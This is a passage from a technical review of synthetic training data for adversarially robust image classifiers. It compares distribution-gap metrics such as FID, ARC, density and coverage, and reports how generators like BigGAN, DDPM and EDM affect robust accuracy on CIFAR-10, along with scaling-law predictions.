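The means and variances haven't changed, so this distance comes entirely from the lost correlation. Waseda and colleagues write their set of variants as pairs, but don't state whether they joined the image and text embeddings before computing the distance. If they didn't, only the alignment score protects against mismatched pairs.

A gap score also doesn't show what kind of difference there is between real and synthetic images. Wang, Schmedding and Huber divide these differences into three groups. The appearance gap covers artifacts such as unrealistic textures, and the quality gap covers structural faults such as a fish with two heads. The content gap covers differences in which combinations of things appear, such as when a generator leaves out unusual scenes like a car in the sea.

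Wang, Schmedding and Huber tested two generators, LSGM and StyleGAN-XL, which had some of the best FIDs for CIFAR-10 at the time. A classifier trained on real images was 93.5% accurate on LSGM's pictures and 98.7% on StyleGAN-XL's, so most synthetic pictures were easy to recognise. Classifiers trained on synthetic pictures did much worse on real ones, especially those trained on StyleGAN-XL's. They concluded from this that the main problem was the content gap, meaning that the pictures looked normal but rare kinds were missing.

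The Fréchet distance doesn't change when the two sets are swapped, so a generator that misses a tenth of the real distribution could get the same score as one that produces unrealistic images a tenth of the time. These two faults may affect adversarial training differently, because missing regions break the coverage condition, while extra unrealistic images can be harmless if the model is large enough.

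The measured gap also depends on the reference data. Researchers can only measure the gap to a finite dataset, not to the true distribution, and Waseda and colleagues use the training set. This can favour copies of the training pictures over more realistic variants. Suppose the details of real pictures have a standard deviation of 1, but those in the training set have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Variants whose details are redrawn from the true distribution are as varied as real pictures, yet their squared gap to the training set is 0.25. Exact copies have a measured gap of zero, although their squared gap to the true distribution is 0.25.

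If annotators mostly mention people and rarely mention backgrounds, accurate background descriptions will be far from the original captions. Some of that distance may reflect a real fault, such as wordiness that human writers avoid. The rest comes from valid captions that the training set lacks, which one-to-many pairing is meant to supply.

### Using CLIP to score CLIP's training data

CLIP's cosine score is a convenient measure of alignment because it needs no human raters, but it does not separate accuracy from completeness. Waseda and colleagues generated four captions for each image, including one that described only the background and one that described only the style. These two scored lower than full captions and reduced the method's average alignment. Yet "a busy street in the evening" can correctly describe a photograph even though it leaves out the man in the foreground, and a false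 caption that names all the right objects might score higher.

Measurement also becomes circular if the same model scores the data and is then trained on them. Suppose CLIP gives a high alignment score to the incorrect caption "a man wears an orange glasses and hat" because the words all fit the picture. Training CLIP on that caption then reinforces the error that produced the high score. Diversity and distribution gap have the same problem when researchers measure them in CLIP's embedding space. If CLIP's embeddings don't capture a visual feature, varying that feature doesn't increase the measured diversity, and getting it wrong doesn't increase the measured gap.

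The circularity is only partial in the comparison by Waseda and colleagues, because they average robustness over CLIP and ALBEF, a different image–text model. A separate model or human judges could be a better check. Agreement between several models would also help, but only where they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Precision and recall split the gap between generated and real data into two parts. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, give the standard definitions. Let P be the distribution of generated items, Q the distribution of real ones, and the support of a distribution the region where its items can occur. Then

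$$\text{precision} = P(\mathrm{supp}\, Q), \qquad \text{recall} = Q(\mathrm{supp}\, P)$$

Precision is the share of generated items that could be real, and recall is the share of real items that the generator could produce. Suppose 10% of real photographs show unusual scenes. A generator that never makes such scenes, but makes only realistic images, has 100% precision and 90% recall. FID would combine both into one number.

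These definitions don't account for how often each kind of item occurs. A generator that makes unusual scenes only once in a million images still has a recall of 100%. Recall is therefore a better measure of the coverage condition than of the matching-distribution condition, which depends on frequencies.

Nobody knows the exact support of a distribution of photographs, so researchers estimate it from a sample. A common method draws a ball around each item, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and treats the union of the balls as the support. An item far from the others gets a very large ball, so one odd real photograph can make many poor generated images count as realistic, and one odd generated image can make many real photographs count as covered.

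Density and coverage, introduced in 2020, reduce this problem by using only the balls around real items. For N real items and M generated ones,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \#\{\, i : y_j \in B_i \,\}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : B_i \text{ contains at least one } y_j \,\}$$

where B_i is the ball around real item i, y_j is a generated item and # counts how many items satisfy the condition. Density replaces precision. It counts how many real balls contain each generated item, so an item that falls only inside one oversized ball adds little. Coverage replaces recall. It is the share of real items with a generated item nearby, which makes it the most direct practical version of the coverage condition. One generated item is enough to cover a ball, however many real items it stands in for. Results also depend on k, the sample sizes and the model that produces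 the embeddings.

### Fidelity and diversity for text

Wang, Manole and colleagues designed a pair of measures for text that do take frequency into account. They divide the Wasserstein distance between generated and reference texts into two parts. Let W be the full Wasserstein distance, which pairs the generated texts with the reference texts so that every reference text receives its proper share. Let W_near be the average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text, with no such requirement. Then

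$$\text{fidelity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{W_{\text{near}}}{\kappa}\Big), \qquad \text{diversity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{W - W_{\text{near}}}{\kappa}\Big)$$

where κ is the average distance between two randomly chosen reference texts. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying them gives exp(−W/κ).

In a reference set with two equally common topics at a distance of 1 from each other, κ is 0.5. If all generated texts match the first topic exactly, fidelity is 1 and diversity is 0.37. If 75% match the first topic and 25% the second, diversity rises to 0.61, although recall is already 100%. If the generated texts are split equally between the topics but each has an odd style that puts it 0.1 away from its nearest reference text, fidelity falls to 0.82 and diversity is 1.

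To test the scores, Wang, Manole and colleagues built ten collections of academic papers or Wikipedia articles, each with ten subject categories. They kept the reference set fixed and increased the number of categories in the evaluated set from one to ten. Diversity rose in all ten collections, while fidelity showed no significant trend in eight of them. In another test, they replaced the reference categories one by one with unrelated ones, and fidelity fell by about 0.01 each time. Precision and recall gave similar results on the Wikipedia collections. Their definitions don't depend on frequency, but estimating their supports from nearest neighbours made them sensitive to it in practice.

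They also tested whether the scores are useful for choosing training data. GPT-4.1 rewrote problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, using between 0.1% and 10% of the original training problems as starting points. This produced seven datasets of similar size but different diversity. They then fine-tuned a small language model on each dataset. Test accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the diversity score and −0.67 with the fidelity score, but the correlation with fidelity was not statistically significant.

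This is good evidence that the diversity score detects repetitive data, but it doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant, because the experiment deliberately kept fidelity similar across the datasets. It also measured ordinary accuracy, without an attacker. The reference set was itself synthetic. Wang, Manole and colleagues chose this because the difference in style between real GSM8K problems and the rewritten ones would have obscured the differences in diversity. For adversarial training on images, researchers also want to measure the difference in style between real and generated data, so they would need a real reference set.

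"Diversity" has a different meaning here than in the measure of Waseda and colleagues. A set is diverse in this sense if it spreads over the reference data in the right proportions, even if it contains nothing new. The difference is clearest for exact copies of the training set, with the training set as the reference:

| Measure | Score for exact copies |
|---|---|
| Cosine alignment | Same as the original pairs |
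| KL divergence from the original | 0, the lowest possible |
| FID | 0, the best possible |
| Precision and recall | 100% for both |
| Density and coverage | About 1 for density, 100% for coverage |
| Vendi score | Same as the training set |
| Fidelity and diversity for text | 1 for both, the best possible |

The copies score badly only on KL divergence. Using new real images as the reference wouldn't change this much, because they come from the same distribution as the training set. To detect copying, researchers have to measure how far each variant is from the training items. Measuring distance from the original pair detects some copies, but it misses a variant that differs from its own original and duplicates another training item.

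## Which generators make image classifiers more robust?

The most direct way to compare generators is to train the same classifier on images from each one. Gowal and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with four generators and a simple statistical model. All five learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so extra real photographs can't explain any gains in robustness.

The statistical model, a Gaussian fit, compresses each training image to 200 numbers, fits a normal distribution to each class and samples from it to produce the blurry random images mentioned earlier. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and turn random codes into new images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. DDPM is an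 early diffusion model.

Gowal and colleagues drew a million images from each generator and mixed them with the original images in the proportion that worked best for it. They trained a WRN-28-10, a network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters. Without generated images, its robust accuracy at 8/255 averaged 54.44% over ten runs, with a spread of 0.39 points.

| Source of added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
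|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Ranking the generators by FID gives mostly the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, but StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, whose images gave 2.56 points more robust accuracy. Differences in FID also poorly predict the size of the gain. VDVAE's FID is 91 lower than the Gaussian fit's, but its images raised robust accuracy by only 0.14 points more. Gowal and colleagues describe only the StyleGAN2 and DDPM gains as significant.

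Filtering complicates the comparison between generators. For VDVAE and BigGAN, Gowal and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 100,000 in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. This improved VDVAE's FID from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78. They did not filter the StyleGAN2 or DDPM images this way, so filtering can't explain the difference between those two.

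The generators differ much more when the original images are left out. A network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the real test set, while one trained only on BigGAN images reached 43.34%. The BigGAN network's robust accuracy was about 95% on new BigGAN images, 51.61 points higher than on the real test set, so much of its robustness didn't carry over to photographs. For the DDPM network, the gap was 5.74 points.

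### The nearest-neighbour test

Gowal and colleagues looked for an explanation in how generated images relate to individual real ones. They took 10,000 generated images, 10,000 training images and the 10,000 test images, and reduced the Inception features of each image to 100 numbers. For every generated image, they found the closest of the other 29,999 images and recorded which set it came from. The share of nearest neighbours from each set is their measure of complementarity. With a perfect generator, all three sets would be random samples from the same distribution, so each share would be about a third.

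The coverage test matches each generated image to the closest test image and counts how many different test images are matched. This differs from the coverage score based on balls around real items. Real training images cover only 52.27% of the test set by this count, so a good generator should score about 52%.

| Images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another image in the same set | Coverage of test set |
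|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 45.6% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 12.2% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 33.8% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 39.1% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 48.3% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 49.1% |

Mixup, which blends two training images, fails the test because 90% of its images are closest to a training image. FID does not detect this problem. Mixup's FID of 7.71 is better than BigGAN's, even though Mixup had not improved adversarial training. Four other common augmentations had a milder form of the same problem, with 60% to 67% of their images closest to a training image and less than 9% closest to a test image.

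The Gaussian fit has the opposite problem. Its blurry images are almost always closest to one another, so they are far from real images, too similar to each other, or both. They still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, so images that fail this test badly can be of some use.

Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorises its training data, since more of its images are closest to training images than to test images. But the difference is only 91 images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The larger share of StyleGAN2 images that are closest to one another is better evidence that it differs from DDPM. That share and the coverage of the test set both rank the five generators in the same order as robust accuracy. Neither measure explains the size of the gaps in robust accuracy. DDPM covers only 0.8 percentage points more of the test set than StyleGAN2, and Gowal and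 colleagues warn that distances between Inception features are inaccurate.

### ARC: telling real from synthetic under attack

Sehwag and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the attacker into account. It starts from a discriminator that distinguishes real images from synthetic ones, given equal numbers of each. Even images that look perfect to a person contain faint traces of the generator, so an ordinary discriminator nearly always succeeds and doesn't help rank generators. A ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, was at least 98.3% accurate against all seven CIFAR-10 generators they tested.

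Small perturbations can hide such traces. Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker change every image by up to ε before the discriminator sees it. If the two distributions are close, a small ε is enough to reduce the discriminator to guessing. If they are far apart, it stays accurate until ε is large. ARC adds up the discriminator's advantage over guessing across all values of ε:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(D, \hat{D}) = \int_0^{\infty} \Big(\mathrm{Racc}^{*}_{\epsilon}(D, \hat{D}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\, d\epsilon$$

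Here D is the real distribution, D̂ is the generated one, and Racc*_ε is the accuracy of the best possible discriminator when the attacker's limit is ε. A lower ARC means a smaller distribution gap.

ARC is related to the conditional Wasserstein distance in the bound described earlier. Take the pairing of real and synthetic images that gives this distance. If two paired images are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, and the discriminator can then only guess. Its accuracy is therefore at most

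$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[\text{distance} > 2\epsilon\big]$$

Subtracting ½ and integrating over ε gives a quarter of the average distance between paired images, so

$$4 \cdot \mathrm{ARC}(D, \hat{D}) \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D, \hat{D})$$

Under this inequality, ARC gives a lower limit on the Wasserstein distance, but guaranteeing robustness would require an upper limit. A low ARC therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and the case for ARC depends on how well it works in experiments.

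Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a separate ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images, and measured each network's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. One generator, DDPM, was a diffusion model, and the other six were GANs.

| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
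| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven generators in the correct order for robust accuracy, while FID is off by 1.7 places on average. WGAN-ALP has the worst FID of the seven but ranks third for robust accuracy, 11 points above DiffBigGAN, which has a much better FID. Sehwag and colleagues recalculated FID with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, and it still wrongly rated DiffBigGAN above DDPM, so the choice of features doesn't explain the errors.

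ARC ranks all seven generators in the correct order of robust accuracy, but it predicts the size of the differences less well. ARC rises by 0.77 from StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP while robust accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, whereas a rise of 0.11 from E2GAN to DiffCrBigGAN comes with a fall of 5.9 points. Three of the generators are also within 1.3 points of each other, so their exact order may be partly due to chance.

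### Gains from adding DDPM images

In their main experiments, Sehwag and colleagues trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic images in each batch, a method they call PORT. With DDPM images, it raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 55.7%. In a larger network, WRN-34-10, robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points and clean accuracy by 2.1. Gains against ℓ2 attacks were similar, up to 6.7 points. On three datasets, they compared DDPM with a leading GAN:

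| Dataset | No synthetic images | GAN images | DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.1% | 52.5% (StyleGAN) | 60.6% |
| CelebA | 60.2% | 63.1% (StyleFormer) | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels square | 28.1% | 28.2% (BigGAN) | 28.4% |

The choice of generator made a large difference on CIFAR-10 but hardly any on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain may have been small because Sehwag and colleagues added only 400,000 DDPM images to 1.2 million real ones, whereas on CIFAR-10 they added ten million to 50,000.

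StyleGAN images slightly reduced robust accuracy in Sehwag and colleagues' experiments, while StyleGAN2 images raised it by 3.73 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. The difference may come from how the two groups weighted real and synthetic images. Gowal and colleagues tuned the mixture separately for each generator, while Sehwag and colleagues chose their weighting in tests with DDPM images. A poor result with one fixed mixture therefore doesn't show that a generator's images are useless.

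### Newer diffusion models

Both groups found DDPM to be the best generator, which left open whether a better diffusion model would help more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model, and kept almost the same training method. EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 was 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, though people can't tell the two models' images apart.

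A WRN-70-16 network (267 million parameters) trained with 50 million EDM images reached 70.69% robust accuracy. The previous best without extra real images was 66.11%, which used the same architecture, batch size and number of training epochs, but 100 million DDPM images. EDM therefore gave 4.58 points more with half as many images.

EDM's advantage over DDPM was smaller with less data. With a million EDM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with the 60.73% that Gowal and colleagues got from DDPM. The gap shrinks to 1.8 points against a 2022 method that reached 61.51% with a million DDPM images and the same network, batch size and number of epochs. Other settings may explain part of that gap. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, added about half a point in tests by Wang and colleagues.

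Without generated images, robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 54.37% in epoch 91 and fell to 45.29% by epoch 400. In this decline, called robust overfitting, the network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked test images. Adding a million EDM images prevented the decline and let the network use the full training time.

Adding simple augmentations to the EDM images did not improve results. Wang and colleagues tried five, including one designed for adversarial training, and got between 62.81% and 63.30%, compared with 63.35% for ordinary cropping and flipping. This fits the nearest-neighbour results, in which such edits mostly produced images close to the training set.

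Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe Wang and colleagues' method as the state-of-the-art framework for adversarial training and use its EDM images in their own CIFAR-10 experiments. They also trained the classifier to make its internal features on attacked images similar to those that a diffusion model computes for the unattacked versions. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even when the training set already included images from the same diffusion model. Sampling images therefore doesn't pass on everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

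### When is FID a usable guide?

Wang and colleagues concluded that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. Their main evidence comes from varying the number of steps EDM takes to turn noise into an image. They tested a class-conditional version, which makes an image for a requested class, and an unconditional one, whose images they labelled with a classifier. Each result uses a WRN-28-10 and a million generated images.

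| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version, FID and robust accuracy are both best at 20 steps, and ranking the step counts by either measure gives almost the same order. However, most of the differences are tiny. Robust accuracy varies by at most 0.32 points from 15 to 40 steps, and it varied by about 0.12 points when training was repeated with identical settings. The strong result is the gap of about five points between 5 and 20 steps.

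A second test used an older diffusion model with three sampling methods. As FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then 2.98, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and 61.46%. FID is a reasonable guide in these cases, probably because the trained model stays the same. Poor sampling degrades its images, which raises FID, while most other properties of the generator change little.

FID can be badly misleading when comparing generators from different families, because they have different kinds of fault. Without generated data, the WRN-28-10 networks of Wang and colleagues and of Gowal and colleagues had almost the same robust accuracy, 54.37% and 54.44%, so their results are roughly comparable. Diffusion images with an FID of 10.06 raised robust accuracy to 60.53%, while StyleGAN2 images with an FID of 2.57 raised it to 58.17%. Even five-step EDM images, with an FID of 35.54, gave higher robust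 accuracy than BigGAN images with an FID of 13.78.

FID can also mislead because it doesn't account for labels. With ten sampling steps, class-conditional EDM had a worse FID (2.48) than unconditional EDM at its best (1.96), but gave higher robust accuracy, at 62.81%. This may be because the class-conditional images had more accurate labels.

The same improvement in FID does not increase robust accuracy equally on every dataset. Switching from DDPM to EDM reduced FID by about 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With a million generated images, robust accuracy exceeded the best earlier result for the same network by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.8 on SVHN.

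More recent work suggests that FID can be unreliable even within one diffusion model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, made eight sets of 50,000 images with one DDPM, varying the sampling method and the number of steps. They used each set to train a pre-processor, a network that cleans up images before they reach a fixed classifier. Better FID went with higher robust accuracy overall, and FID and the other quality measures each explained 70–76% of the variation.

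Most of that correlation comes from a split between two groups. The four sets with an FID below 37 gave 26.7% to 31.8% robust accuracy, and the four above 44 gave 7.4% to 9.5%. FID did not predict robust accuracy within the better group, where the set with the worst FID, 36.52, had the highest accuracy. The experiment used a ten-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, and trained a pre-processor instead of the classifier itself, so it is weaker evidence about adversarial training than the tests by Wang and colleagues. It still supports using FID to reject very poor images, but not to choose among fairly good ones.

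*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) disputes the claim of Wang and colleagues more directly. Changing the style of synthetic images made their FID worse but improved the classifiers trained on them. Among classifiers trained only on synthetic images, robustness on TinyImageNet was highest when every image was stylised, and clean accuracy was highest when 80% were. The study tested robustness to corruptions such as noise or blur, not to changes designed to fool a particular model. Its results are good evidence that FID doesn't measure usefulness for training in general, but they don't show whether stylised images would help against adversarial attacks.

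A small training run is more reliable than FID for choosing between different families of generators. Sehwag and colleagues found differences of up to 20 points using only a ResNet-18 and a million images per generator. ARC gave the same ranking but may not save much computation, because it requires a separate adversarially trained discriminator for every perturbation size.

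## Can more data, larger models or real images make up for a distribution gap?

Gowal and colleagues mixed the blurry images from the Gaussian fit with real images, which raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points even though the blurry images had a very poor FID. The result depended on the proportions of the mix.

### Mixing generated images with real ones

Written out, the weighted sum of losses that they minimized is:

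$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[W_\theta(x, y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[W_\theta(x, \hat{y})\big]$$

W is the worst-case loss defined earlier, y is the correct label of a real image, and ŷ is the label that an ordinary classifier gives a generated image. The mixing factor α is the share of real images in each training batch.

With Gaussian images, every mixture from 50% to 90% real improved robust accuracy, while mixtures with less than 50% real images lowered it. The best mixture, 80% real, gained 0.93 points, about as much as TRADES, a widely used training loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. The 0.93 figure may be slightly too high because it is the best of several results, but chance is unlikely to explain gains across the whole range.

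The mixing factor balances realism against complementarity, because a larger share of real images means repeating each one more often. Gowal and colleagues trained on 20 million images in total, equivalent to 400 passes through the 50,000 real images. At 80% real, the network trains on each real image about 320 times and on each of the million generated images about four times. At 20% real, it trains on each real image about 80 times and on each generated image about 16 times.

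### Larger networks

Larger networks handle unrealistic training images better. In the earlier test with 99% Gaussian images and BigGAN images in place of real data, the 17.37-point gap was between a large WRN-70-16 and a small ResNet-18.

This gap is much bigger than the usual advantage of a large network on CIFAR-10:

| Network | No generated images | 1 million DDPM images | 100 million DDPM images |
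|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

The WRN-70-16 is 6.5 points ahead of the ResNet-18 without generated images and 7.6 points ahead with 100 million DDPM images. These gaps are only roughly comparable with the 17.37 points, because BigGAN images are easier to classify than photographs, but they still suggest that capacity matters most when the training data are poor. The differences between large and small networks also shrank when Gowal and colleagues reduced the share of Gaussian images in the BigGAN test.

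Good generated data can also make up for a smaller model. A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million DDPM images was more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained without any. Part of that gain may come from longer training, because the runs with 100 million images lasted five times as long as the others.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, five million DDPM images raised robust accuracy by only 0.18 points for a ResNet-50 but by 0.86 points for the larger ResNet-152. When training was half as long, the same images raised the ResNet-152's robust accuracy by 2.27 points, so longer training on real images provided some of the same benefit.

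Increasing computation alone improves robustness slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying their size, the loss, the number of attack steps and whether training included a million DDPM images. The best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times more computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. The choice of loss mattered a lot without synthetic data. Adding synthetic data made it matter less and made network size matter more.

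### A scaling law that includes FID

Debenedetti and colleagues did not vary the quality of the synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did, and fitted scaling laws to the results. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. They made images with seven generator settings:

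| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

PFGM++ is related to diffusion models, and Discriminator Guidance uses a discriminator to steer a diffusion model towards more realistic images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets (the family that includes the WRN-28-10) with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each network trained on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from a single setting, and almost always used each image only once.

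Their main formula has three terms:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B(\mathrm{FID})}{D^{0.23}} + E(\mathrm{FID})$$

L is the loss on real test images, combining performance with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third term, E, is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

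FID affects both the floor and the benefit of data:

$$E(\mathrm{FID}) = E_0\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{c}, \qquad B(\mathrm{FID}) = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

A higher FID raises the floor. It also makes B smaller, which leaves less loss for additional images to remove.

The rounded floors that Bartoldson and colleagues report are enough to estimate c. The floor is 0.48 at an FID of 0 and 0.56 at an FID of 1.76, so

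$$\frac{0.56}{0.48} \approx 1.17 = 2.76^{\,c}, \qquad c \approx 0.15$$

At an FID of 6.79, the floor is then about 0.48 × 7.79^0.15, or roughly 0.66. The full fit has c = 0.16, which gives nearly the same result.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The three floors correspond to about 90%, 84% and 76%. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one percentage point lower.

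According to the formula, more images can only partly make up for a distribution gap. Increasing the dataset from 5 million to 100 million images lowers the loss by about 0.11 at an FID of 1.76 and 0.08 at an FID of 6.79, but the worse FID raises the loss floor, which more data can't lower. For a network of any given size, unlimited images with an FID of 6.79 are therefore only about as useful as 100 million images with an FID of 1.76.

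The distribution gap also changes how best to divide additional computation between network size and number of images. According to separate fits for each generator, the best use of ten times more computation with PFGM++ images was a network about 3.6 times larger and 2.7 times more images. With five-step EDM images, it was a network 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more images.

### How reliable is the scaling law?

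Bartoldson and colleagues left six-step EDM and PFGM++ out of the fit, and the formula still predicted the losses for both settings well. It fitted poorly when they included the five-step EDM images, which have the worst FID, so they fitted a more complex formula in which low image quality limits how much a network can gain from additional images. That formula fits all seven settings but estimates the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48 for an FID of 0, so there is stronger evidence that a floor exists than for its exact height.

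The main formula is also unreliable for small datasets. Below a few hundred thousand images, it predicts a lower loss from images with an FID of 6.79 than from images with an FID of 1.76. Bartoldson and colleagues used at least 5 million images, so datasets this small are far outside the range they tested.

All seven settings use diffusion models or closely related models, so the law may not hold across different families of generators, where FID is a poor guide.

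### How much do real images add?

Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling laws to choose network and dataset sizes for new training runs. One network, trained on 300 million synthetic images and no real ones, reached 71.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, above the previous record of 71.07%. But the generators that made those images had learned from real CIFAR-10 photographs, so the result doesn't show that real data are unnecessary.

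Their best network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, reached 73.71%. It trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones and used 300 million different synthetic images. The extra two points can't be attributed entirely to the real images, because this run was also longer, with 500 million training samples.

A cleaner test comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. With 50 million EDM images available, they changed only the share of generated images in training. These results use a 40-step PGD attack:

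| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Replacing the last 10% of real images with generated ones reduced performance by only 0.21 points, which could be due to chance, while removing all the generated images reduced it by nearly 17 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues had found that 80% generated images worked best for WideResNets trained on EDM images, the reverse of the best mixture for Gaussian images.

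Real images help much more when the generator is poor:

| Generated images | Generated images only | Best mixture with real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million from BigGAN | 43.34% | 55.99% | 12.65 points |
| 1 million from DDPM | 58.43% | 60.73% | 2.30 points |
| 50 million from EDM | 73.56% | 73.77% | 0.21 points |

The first two rows use a WRN-28-10 and AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, while the last row is the vision transformer test. The number of images also differs, so the generator doesn't explain the whole pattern. The comparison between BigGAN and DDPM is more direct. Mixing real images with BigGAN's prevented most of the harm from the distribution gap, but the network scored only 1.55 points higher than one trained on real images alone, so BigGAN's images weren't very useful.

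### The current record and the predicted plateau

The highest known AutoAttack accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still the 75.28% that Bunzel listed in July 2026. MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 achieved it with the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

A vision transformer from Wu and colleagues came close in 2025, with 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. Longer training made a large difference, as the same type of network reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, using only EDM images and the original training set.

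The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹. These predictions extrapolate far beyond their experiments, and a better training method could change them.

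To find out why the formula has a floor, the research team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid, meaning that the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted.

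Some invalid images were ambiguous, but for 39% of all invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looked like a dog. A classifier that correctly labels such a picture as a dog is counted as wrong on the benchmark. A classifier that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%.

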